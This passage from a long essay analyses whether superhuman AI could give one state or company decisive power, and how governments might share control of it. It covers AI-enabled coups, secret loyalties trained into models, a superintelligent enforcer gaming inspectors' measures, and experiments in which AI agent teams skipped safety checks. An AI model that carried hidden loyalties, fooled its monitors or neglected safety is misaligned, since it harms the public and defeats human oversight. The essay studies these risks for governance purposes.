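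Step 4 depends on the speed, scale and concentration of progress after AGI. If progress is slow, rivals have time to catch up. If it levels off just above human ability, the project gains something like a large staff of clever people. If progress depends on outsiders, they can bargain, as the Dutch could by withholding lithography machines. MacAskill and Hadshar argue only that nobody can rule out progress that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

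Bostrom had asked a similar question in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made "decisive strategic advantage" a common term. He compared how long a machine would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with the leading project's usual lead over the next. For earlier strategic technologies, that lead had usually been a few months to a few years. If the machine needed only days, the first project would probably finish before anyone else got started, but if it needed decades, several would probably advance together.

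MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world. Its government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. The American government has already made one AI company withdraw models. Nobody has that kind of power over a government's own project, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until they got a copy of the weights. A coalition would be harder to stop because it would have more force, fewer outside enemies and perhaps the whole chip supply chain within its borders. Forethought's nine governments would therefore be less likely than the United States alone to produce a dictator, but more likely to dominate the countries they left out.

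### Rulers who need nobody

A project that won the race would have less power if it still needed millions of people to carry out its orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), another Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that it might not need them. Even dictators have needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse orders. The report describes three ways AI could let a small group do without them. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that governments and armies then use. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a seizure of power, design weapons and break into computers.

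Hobbes, Hampton and Myerson all assumed that rulers need people. A ruler with an obedient army of machines would have strength that no subject had supplied or could withdraw, and would have no captains to reward. Madison's limit of one soldier for every hundred people would no longer apply, because it reflected how many men a country could pay and spare from other work. Administrators' refusals would not matter either once machines did their jobs.

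Hobbes reassured readers in chapter 19 of *Leviathan* that a monarch has a selfish reason to look after his subjects, because his riches, power and honour come only from their riches, strength and reputation. A ruler whose machines did the farming, building and fighting would not have that reason. But Hobbes's militia argument would become stronger, because machines might obey whoever controlled their training more reliably than soldiers obey a commander.

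Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, which might make the systems more dependable than Caesar's legions were. But this safeguard would last only until somebody retrained them, so it depends on who controls the project, as in step 1 of MacAskill and Hadshar's argument.

Current AI systems can't replace most officials. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six leading models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for an employee when tested on real tasks from its work. But a usurper would not have to replace every official. A clerk who pays pensions would probably go on paying them under a new ruler, out of habit. The usurper would need machines only for work that people might refuse to do, such as storming a parliament, which KGB officers refused to do in 1991.

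### How far ahead the leaders are

At the end of 2026, no company has a long lead in released models. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October. Three weeks later, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Hong reports that Fable 5.2 and Astra also top Epoch AI's index. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. But companies may keep stronger models for their own use, so the real gaps could be wider than in these rankings.

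METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has a measure that helps to translate a lead in months into a difference in capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the doubling time is d months and a company is L months ahead, its models can do tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as its rival's models can. A six-month lead is about 1.7 doublings, so the leader's models can do tasks about 3.2 times as long. The best public models reach up to 27 hours, and a rival six months behind would reach about eight and a half.

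That is roughly the difference between a contractor who can work alone for three days and one who needs checking every evening. A firm with the weaker contractor can split up the work and check it more often, though the work will be slower and somewhat worse. A lead of this size is valuable in business, and perhaps more so in hacking, where finding one flaw before the other side does can be enough. But it seems unlikely to let one company or country rule the others. In the inequality for sharing power, the lead raises the chance that a seizure succeeds, but does not bring that chance near 1.

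The same multiple of task length can represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. For longer tasks, each doubling of length adds a fairly steady amount of difficulty, so tripling the time horizon at today's frontier probably takes real progress. The growth rate of time horizons seems well established. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but an error that affected all models equally would not change the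 ratio between leader and follower.

The same lead in months is a bigger advantage when progress is faster. The table shows how many times longer the leader's tasks would be than its rival's. The two faster rates are only illustrations.

| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1.8 months | 3.2 | 10 | 102 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

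METR looked for signs of such an acceleration in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the blogger Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speedup. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions.

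If AI speeds up everybody's research equally, a lead stays the same length in months but represents a larger gap in capability. A company that keeps its best systems to itself could gain more. If its research runs twice as fast as its rivals', it adds a month to its lead every month.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizon in OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

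Tasks that call for judgement may hold research back too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Choosing a research direction is similar, because nobody can quickly check whether the choice was good. If AI stays weak at this, an intelligence explosion would slow to the speed of the people making the choices. These are good reasons to doubt that the bottom row of the table describes next year, but weaker reasons to think it will never apply, since as recently as March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of only about an hour.

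### The gap in computing capacity

The United States leads China by much more in computing capacity than in models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. They found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

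Single sites may not represent whole countries, but chip production supports the same conclusion. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing capacity as Nvidia and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

Computing capacity limits how many copies of a model can run at once. If two countries had equally good AGI but one had fourteen times the other's capacity, it could put fourteen times as many AI workers on research, hacking or weapon design. A country could therefore match its rival's models, as open-weight developers nearly do, and still fall behind once AI was doing most of the work.

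No single company has such an advantage over the others. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that Microsoft, Meta, and Anthropic with Amazon have each held it. In a separate analysis, it estimates that most AI computing capacity probably isn't used by the leading developers. But the record-holding sites are in the United States, whose government could take control of them. This supports MacAskill and Hadshar's view that a state is more likely than a company to get a decisive advantage.

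### Factories and followers

James Fearon, the political scientist who described the commitment problem, doubts that even a large lead in AI would let one country dominate the others. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AGI that works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. People still have to build the factories, organise production and train the armed forces to use the drones, and different departments will disagree about thousands of small decisions.

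These delays give rivals time to catch up. A six-month lead is worth little if the resulting weapon takes two years to produce, unless the leader can hold back its rivals in the meantime. Expanding computing power faster would also be difficult. Companies already spend close to a trillion dollars a year on AI, and Epoch AI points out that a large acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

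Rivals can also learn from the leader. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so the company evidently thinks ideas alone would help its competitors.

Delays in building things matter less for software attacks, because neither a superhuman hacker nor a system that is very good at persuading or blackmailing officials needs a new factory. Fearon thinks cyberattacks could give a military advantage in the short run, particularly if only one side could find and remove its enemy's software from its own systems. But an attacker would need to succeed very broadly to rule a country through cyberattacks, because local police and officials could keep working without many of their computers.

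### What nuclear weapons would still protect

Nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon argues that superhuman AI would not change this unless it could destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept them afterwards.

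Destroying a country's nuclear weapons would mean finding its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores and hitting them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse at full scale, and the defender could add decoys. Stopping any weapons that survived would be no easier, because a country that lost faith in its missiles could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. A general could also choose a plan of attack by tossing a coin in a closed room, and even a superintelligence could not predict the result without information from inside the room.

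Fearon admits that mind control of leaders or officers would defeat these defences. He considers such a possibility fanciful, and adds that if it were real, nuclear weapons might not be among the five most pressing problems.

His argument is convincing about conquering well-armed nuclear states, but it doesn't apply to most countries. Of the eight foreign partners in Forethought's project, only Britain has nuclear weapons, and its submarines carry missiles from a stock it shares with the United States. If American troops locked the partners out of the data centres, the other seven would have no nuclear deterrent of their own. Nuclear weapons also wouldn't protect citizens from a coup, since the people resisting it could hardly threaten to destroy their own capital. Superhuman AI could therefore be decisive inside a country, and against most other countries, without being decisive against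 Russia or China.

### Why the case for a race is also a case against it

If superhuman AI might be decisive, a government seems to have a strong reason to build it first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind this reasoning also make the race dangerous. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would require a sudden leap in military ability, since rivals could match a gradual one, and a way to overcome nuclear deterrence. They don't defend these assumptions, but they argue that anyone who accepts them should expect three dangers:

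- **War:** A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The leader could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could keep an enormous project secret, or if they thought they could win the race themselves. But if rivals have a real chance of winning, the leader can't count on victory.
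- **Loss of control:** A system that can defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also threaten the country that built it. Competition leaves less time to make the system safe.
- **Tyranny at home:** Whoever controls the system would have the same advantage over the country's own courts, legislature and citizens.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In an invented example of a trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each government, winning against a rival that holds back is worth 3, a race is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it expects 4q from restraint and 3q + (1 − q) from racing. Restraint is better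 if q is more than one half, so inspections that make each side more confident that the other will hold back could prevent a race.

This conclusion depends on how much a government values winning alone. A leader who trusts his engineers to keep control of the system, and who would welcome freedom from courts and elections, might put the value at 10 instead of 3. He would then race regardless of what he expected his rival to do. The danger of tyranny at home deters only leaders who would be worse off under it, so Katzke and Futerman's argument is stronger for governments whose leaders are accountable to others.

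Someone who agrees with Fearon about deterrence can reject both the case for a race and Katzke and Futerman's warning about war, since both assume that AI would be decisive. But governments may act on that assumption even if it is false. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think a decisive advantage may well be impossible, yet warn that fear of one could provoke a preventive attack. Progress by a private company could be enough to cause alarm. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the work of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system had become superhuman at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

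Patell and Guest note that a rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use the advantage to destroy other countries' independence. If the rival gives each of these an even chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, it will see a one in eight chance of losing its independence. Some governments might risk a war to avoid that. If the United States could convince the rival that the chance of hostile use was only one in ten, the rival's estimate would fall to one in forty, even if American AI were no less powerful.

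## Designs for sharing control of superhuman AI

A government can reduce a rival's fear of its AI by giving the rival some control over it. Forethought's proposed project for nine governments is an unusually concrete design for doing this. William MacAskill calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He published it as work in progress and did not expect to continue the research. In the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about such a project. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what people intend.

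Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the plan as a bargain in which other countries get real influence over a few decisions and the United States runs the project from day to day. The plan gives enough numbers to calculate the extent of that influence.

### Votes and vetoes

The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree not to train frontier models without permission, would share 10 per cent, half of it equally and half according to population. Governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but only governments would get votes with their shares.

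Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. These presumably include the budget, the staff, the guards and the timetable for training runs. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. Forethought's examples include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting the goals that company may train into it, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

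The United States could block any major decision, since everyone else together has at most 48 per cent. Any four founders could block one too, even four that held less than 8 per cent of the votes between them. Whether the two-thirds rule for votes also restrains the United States depends on who buys the equity:

| Who has votes | Total votes | US share | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
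| The nine founders | 67 | 78% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| The same, plus governments that buy all the remaining equity | 100 | 52% | No |

If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the second row would apply permanently. Other governments would have to buy more than one percentage point of the equity before the United States needed anybody else's votes. Until then, only the rule about six founders would restrain it. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits that rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes, so under it the United States could at first make every major decision by itself. This is probably an oversight, but it shows how much the eight partners depend on the six-founder rule.

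The draft also treats enforcing the project's agreements as a major decision. The United States could therefore veto a penalty for its own violation, which is the kind of veto Baruch wanted to abolish for atomic weapons. The draft does not say who decides whether a decision is major. If the board decides this by simple majority, the United States controls the outcome. An American manager could then install a new version of the model as routine maintenance, even if the partners objected that it was a deployment and needed their consent.

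Countries outside the founding group would have very little say. If the eight partners divided their share equally, New Zealand, with about five million people, would have 1.9 per cent. India, with more than a sixth of the world's population, would get about 1 per cent from the reserved equity. MacAskill admits that this is unjust to most of humanity. He defends it by arguing that the United States is essential to any such plan and would not accept less influence.

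### Who commands the machines

The split weights would give the partners a power that doesn't depend on votes. Forethought suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. Suppose any two of three people should be able to recover a secret number. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. If the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 with each step to the right, its heights at the first three steps are 10, 13 and 16. Each person gets one of these points as their share. Any two people can draw the line and find the 7, but one person alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require six shares out of nine, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

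Of the 84 possible groups of six among the nine founders, 28 exclude the United States. Six partners could therefore open the weights without American consent, even though the United States could lawfully veto their release.

But the lock protects the weights only while they are stored. Chips must be able to use the weights to run the model, so soldiers who seize a data centre where it is running also get a working system. A new model's weights also exist on the machines that train it before anyone can encrypt them and hand out the parts. Engineers could reduce these dangers with chips that keep the weights encrypted whenever they are off the chip and that need new permission from six founders every day. The United States would then need its partners every day, as a president needs Congress to fund the army every year. But any four founders could halt the project on any day. And a government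 that controlled the data centre could have its best engineers try to break the chips' protection, perhaps with the AI's help.

MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept foreign-controlled kill switches. He mentions a milder variant in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own.

Hobbes would ask whom the machines obey. An AI company, probably an American one, would develop the AI under contract, and half the computing capacity would be on American soil. The plan relies mainly on limits on the AI's goals, which should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. A model trained this way might refuse a president's order to lock out the partners. But that protection depends on the partners' control over later training, and they could have their own staff present only if the board, where the United States has an ordinary majority, agreed.

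The partners' best protection may be their half of the computing capacity. If American troops seized the data centres in the United States, the eight partners would still have data centres with the same total capacity, and any six of them could open the weights. Both sides would then have the same AI and equal means to run it, much like the balance of uranium plants that Lilienthal's consultants wanted in 1946. The balance would be fragile because six governments would have to agree before the partners could run the AI, while the American half would have a single commander. If agreement took a month and the seized system doubled its abilities every month, the partners would start with an AI half as capable.

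The seats and locks have to make keeping a shared arrangement worth more than trying to seize sole control. Using the same invented stakes as before, sole control is worth 100, a failed seizure loses 50, and a 52 per cent share is worth 52. The United States then does better to keep the agreement unless its chance of a successful seizure is above 0.68. If seizing control meant losing its partners' engineers and chip-making equipment, so that sole control was worth only 75, the threshold would rise to about 0.82. Forethought's list of American gains from a joint project includes shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Most of these gains end once the system works, which is about when it becomes worth seizing.

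### What happened to Intelsat

Intelsat, MacAskill's model, was a project the United States could have carried out alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that in 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a satellite system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and had ordered its first satellite before the international agreement existed. The American government still wanted partners, partly because it hoped to win over poorer countries in its competition with the Soviet Union.

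Under Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, each member's votes depended on its expected use of the satellite system. The United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes, and a cap on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent. COMSAT, the American member, ran the system. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which required some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if sixty days passed without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had that many votes. If all three sided with Washington, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. Members made most decisions unanimously.

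The American position then weakened. The interim agreement had obliged the United States to call a conference on a permanent one, and everybody expected the permanent terms to be less favourable to it. The new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent however much the country used the system, and Intelsat itself took over management from COMSAT by 1979. Votes on the new board still depended mainly on use, according to the treaty text published by JAXA, the Japanese space agency. Members lost interest in a joint system as satellites became common and undersea fibre-optic cables took over telephone calls, and they privatised Intelsat in 2001.

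This is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes give up a majority it could have kept. But the United States gave up control of a telephone network, and it kept its military satellites separate. It also needed its partners throughout, because a call from New York to Paris needs a ground station at each end. A finished superhuman AI could run in an American data centre without any foreign partners.

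MacAskill copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate. Members would have to replace his interim treaty within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's delay helped the United States' partners, whose use of the satellites grew over time. With AGI, delay may hurt them because of the commitment problem, since the United States would come to the second conference with the AI already running on its territory. The partners would do better to settle the permanent terms first, but a treaty that has to be right at the first attempt is harder to write and sign.

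### Shareholders instead of governments

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving AGI development to companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. He presents this as an improved version of the current system. The host government, most likely the American one, would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing a dangerous product. It would also make them as hard as possible to seize, through laws, treaties, public promises and data centres in several countries.

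Bostrom expects wide ownership to give more people a motive to resist if the president tried to nationalise the company, since American pension funds and wealthy investors would lose money along with foreign governments. They would defend established property law, which he thinks may be sturdier than a new treaty. He also argues that shareholding is less unequal than it looks. He puts the Gini coefficient of worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96.

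Investors can own most of a company without controlling it. In one illustration, Bostrom gives ordinary shares one vote each and the shares of key parties, such as founders, a thousand. If investors held 500 million ordinary shares and the founders held one million of the special shares, the founders would own 0.2 per cent of the company and have two-thirds of the votes. Bostrom would like both kinds of share to be widely held, but the model does not guarantee this.

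Going by Weingast's model, a government might overcome the investors' opposition by taking the foreigners' shares and leaving the Americans' alone, so that the owners with influence in Washington would have no reason to protest. Bostrom wants the host to promise not to force foreign shareholders to sell. Yet in 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban.

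Foreign governments could respond by seizing the data centres on their own soil. Otherwise the host government would keep the final say, as it does now, and its main reason for restraint would be to keep investors' trust. That is a strong reason for a government that needs their money, but a government with a decisive asset would not need it. Bostrom's model is therefore most convincing for AI that is very valuable but not decisive. It also requires no new institution, which matters if AGI arrives before diplomats could agree on a treaty.

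### Rivals who threaten sabotage

Other designs would leave each country with its own AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a system that could dominate it, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want governments to make it stable through clear warnings and agreed limits.

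Suppose a government has a 0.9 chance of gaining sole control if no one interferes. If rivals can stop three-quarters of such attempts, its chance falls to 0.225. With the same stakes as before, an attempt is then worth about −16 on average, so even a government with no share in any joint project would do better not to try. If rivals can stop only a quarter, the chance is 0.675 and an attempt is worth about 51. This kind of deterrence can work without a treaty, a board or a common enforcer, but only if sabotage is reliable.

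Deterring rival AI projects by threatening sabotage is harder than nuclear deterrence. A country can wait to retaliate until a nuclear attack has clearly happened, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, when the evidence is still ambiguous. Data centres are large and visible, which makes them easier to monitor, but developers keep getting more ability out of the same chips through better algorithms, and they can increasingly spread a training run over several sites. Even if countries had equally capable AI, one could still pull ahead by putting its systems to work faster in factories and armies.

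Multi-sovereign deterrence, a more ambitious variant, is meant to repair these weaknesses. An international organisation would hold most of the world's advanced computing capacity at a few secure sites, where members could see what the machines were doing. The organisation could cut off a government that misused AI, and in an extreme case individual states could intervene against the organisation or one another. Like a world state whose members keep their armies, this arrangement avoids a single master only while the members together are stronger than the organisation. The machines the organisation owns might make it stronger than they are.

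The more governments have a right to intervene, the more likely it is that one will do so by mistake or on a pretext. If thirty governments each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 26 per cent a year. Requiring several governments to agree would make mistakes much rarer, but it would also let a violator escape intervention by winning over a few of them.

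### An AI as the enforcer

All these designs rely on governments to punish one another, but governments hesitate, take bribes and favor their allies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) described a possible alternative in *AGI and lock-in*. They argued that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of values unchanged, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a simple version, in which decision-makers write a constitution, train an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it, and then give the AGI the power to do so.

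Such an enforcer would have several attractions for the nine governments. It would have no need for luxury, no career to advance and no children to provide for. It could inspect every site at all hours, doing the tedious work that Lilienthal's consultants expected able scientists to avoid. It would not die, so it would not cause the succession crisis that forces even an absolute monarchy to rely on a rule for choosing the next monarch. The governments could examine it together before switching it on, which nobody can do with a future president. It might also solve the commitment problem by holding a country to the promises it made when it was weaker.

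All this assumes that engineers can give an AI exactly the goal they intend and no other. Grant that assumption, and Hobbes's regress still returns, because somebody must decide whether the enforcer's instructions can change. There are three possibilities:

- **One party can change them.** If the American contractor keeps the ability to retrain the system, whoever controls the contractor has the final say, and the treaty is a statement of its present intentions.
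- **A set number of parties can change them together.** If any six founders can amend the instructions, those six are the sovereign whenever they agree. Hobbes would recognise them as an assembly with a voting rule.
- **Nobody can change them.** The enforcer is then a supreme power with no superior, and the founders' mistakes last as long as it does. The Athenians could get round their ban on talking about Salamis, but nobody could get round this one.

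The second possibility is the most attractive, and it stops the regress as a constitution does. But it keeps control divided only to the extent that the amendment rule is hard to cheat. A government that bribed or threatened five others could lawfully rewrite the treaty, and the machine would enforce the new version as strictly as the old. Replacing human administrators with a perfect enforcer would remove their corruption, but also the chance that they would delay carrying out an order they thought corrupt.

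Someone must also interpret the instructions. Suppose the treaty forbids military use of the AI, and one founder asks it to design a vaccine that would also protect soldiers against the founder's own biological weapons. If the enforcer decides what "military use" means, Bishop Hoadly would call it the true lawgiver. If it refers the question to the founders, they have to agree on an answer, as they would without an enforcer. The enforcer therefore helps most with clear rules, such as "no training run above this size outside the project", and least with ambiguous ones, which the founders are most likely to quarrel over.

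Anthropic's control of its AI model, Claude, already poses a smaller version of the problem. The company has published what it calls a constitution, which instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the political economist Andy Hall calls the document thoughtful but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it whenever it likes. The company could even retrain Claude to believe that whatever Anthropic does is ethical. Hall compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, who believed in religious toleration and abolished torture but left no institution that could hold his successors to his principles.

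The comparison is fair as far as legal power goes. A published text can still act as a red line in Weingast's sense, because employees and customers can see when the company departs from it and may leave if it does. But the company is then constrained by those people, not by Claude.

Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members with a contractual right to see safety tests and internal deliberations. It could delay the release of a model by 90 days, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the longest tasks that models can manage get about 77 per cent longer in 90 days, so the delay would hurt the company and give it a motive to remove the board. A court could enforce the contract against a company, but the nine governments have no such court, so Hall's proposal would not solve their problem.

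### Checks that fail together

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that many weak checks on an AI enforcer would add up to a strong one. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. He then asks what would happen to six ordinary requirements, such as accountability and the possibility of correction, if a superintelligent system held a limited office under human supervision.

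Rost's clearest example is a central bank. Its reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question the governor, and the government can decline to reappoint him if his answers are bad. One of these checks can be weak while the other two remain strong. Rost argues that all three weaken at once when a system is far more capable than its supervisors. They can't follow its reasoning, so they can't judge its answers or know when to punish it. Punishment also fails if the system can find a way around it.

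Adding checks helps little if they can all fail for the same reason. Three independent checks that each miss one abuse in ten will all miss the same abuse only once in a thousand times. But if the supervisors understand what the system is doing only nine times out of ten, and all three checks fail whenever the supervisors don't understand it, about 101 abuses in a thousand get through. A fourth check of the same kind would reduce this only to about 100.

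The same reasoning applies to Forethought's board, where six founders must consent to a deployment. If all six rely on one set of safety tests from the company that built the model, a mistake in those tests misleads them all. To check the model independently, they would need their own testers, with their own methods and direct access to the model. That would be expensive, and each additional team would be another way for the weights to leak.

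Rost may be too pessimistic about judging results. People can tell that a roof leaks without knowing how to build one, and they might judge an AI enforcer by whether the treaty holds. Rost accepts that judging by results is the most promising route to legitimate authority for such a system, but he argues that a system much cleverer than its judges could shape the measures they use. For example, a government could see a record of perfect compliance because the system had learned which violations the inspectors look for. This objection is weaker for results that people can see for themselves, such as whether foreign troops have crossed a border, than for results that only the system reports.

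Rost also sorts the failures by how hard they are to repair. Better institutions might keep the system within its assigned field and prevent everything from depending on one machine. He thinks new theory is needed to explain how a government can justify itself to people who can't follow its reasons, and how people can contest the decisions of something that always outperforms them. Critics could reply that he tests a superhuman system by standards written for humans, so it was bound to fail. Rost answers that existing institutions pass some of his tests and fail others, so the tests don't guarantee failure. This is a good defense of the tests, but it leaves open whether people would, or should, give up some of those standards in return for an enforcer that kept the peace.

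### AIs that watch other AIs

Supervisors who can't understand a superhuman system might use similar systems to watch it. Rost suggests having several systems with different goals check one another, though he doesn't analyse how they would behave. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats the most capable AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside the people, the state and business, with checks and balances among all four.

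Madison would ask where AI systems that watch one another get wills of their own. If one company trains all the systems and can retrain them, they are like judges whom a king can dismiss at will. If nobody can retrain them, they may be independent, but people can no longer correct them. Having each founder train its own system and use it to watch the others would come closer to Madison's idea, because the systems would inherit their owners' rivalry.

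So far, evidence on how AI systems behave in groups comes from cooperative teams. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 tasks and found that teams achieved business goals better than a single AI agent but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause.

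In one experiment, AI agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below 1,000 dollars a patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95 per cent would cost an average of about 1,445 dollars a patient. This let the researchers see which goal the agents sacrificed. They compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the program into eight parts, one for each coder.

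With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models Srinivasan and colleagues tried, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. The researchers had another model read the transcripts and found that teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. Coders tended to treat the safety of the whole program as somebody else's job. Averaged over the models, a single agent did 24 points better than a team, but the difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers allowed for the differences in testing, noticing and fixing.

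The gap varied a great deal with the task. In a second experiment, on a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the link to neglected checking was weaker. A government could not predict how an AI would behave in one kind of team by testing it alone or in a different kind of team.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with a single agent responsible for the whole program and able to change any part of it. The team did best when one member had authority over everything, which fits Hobbes's view better than Madison's.

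But the experiment had no Madisonian check, because the agents were copies of one model with a shared purpose, and none of them had anything to gain from exposing another's mistake. The researchers also studied only Anthropic's models. The results do show that adding watchers is not enough, and that a watcher needs a clear duty and the power to act on it.

Nine governments that wanted their AI systems to monitor one another could apply this directly. Each system would need to monitor the whole project, have the right to test the shared model on real tasks, and have an owner who would suffer if it missed something. The systems would also have to come from different developers, since copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things. The leading developers are now nearly all American, so eight of the nine governments would have to buy their monitoring systems from the United States,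 the country they most needed to monitor.

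## Who has the final say over frontier AI in 2026

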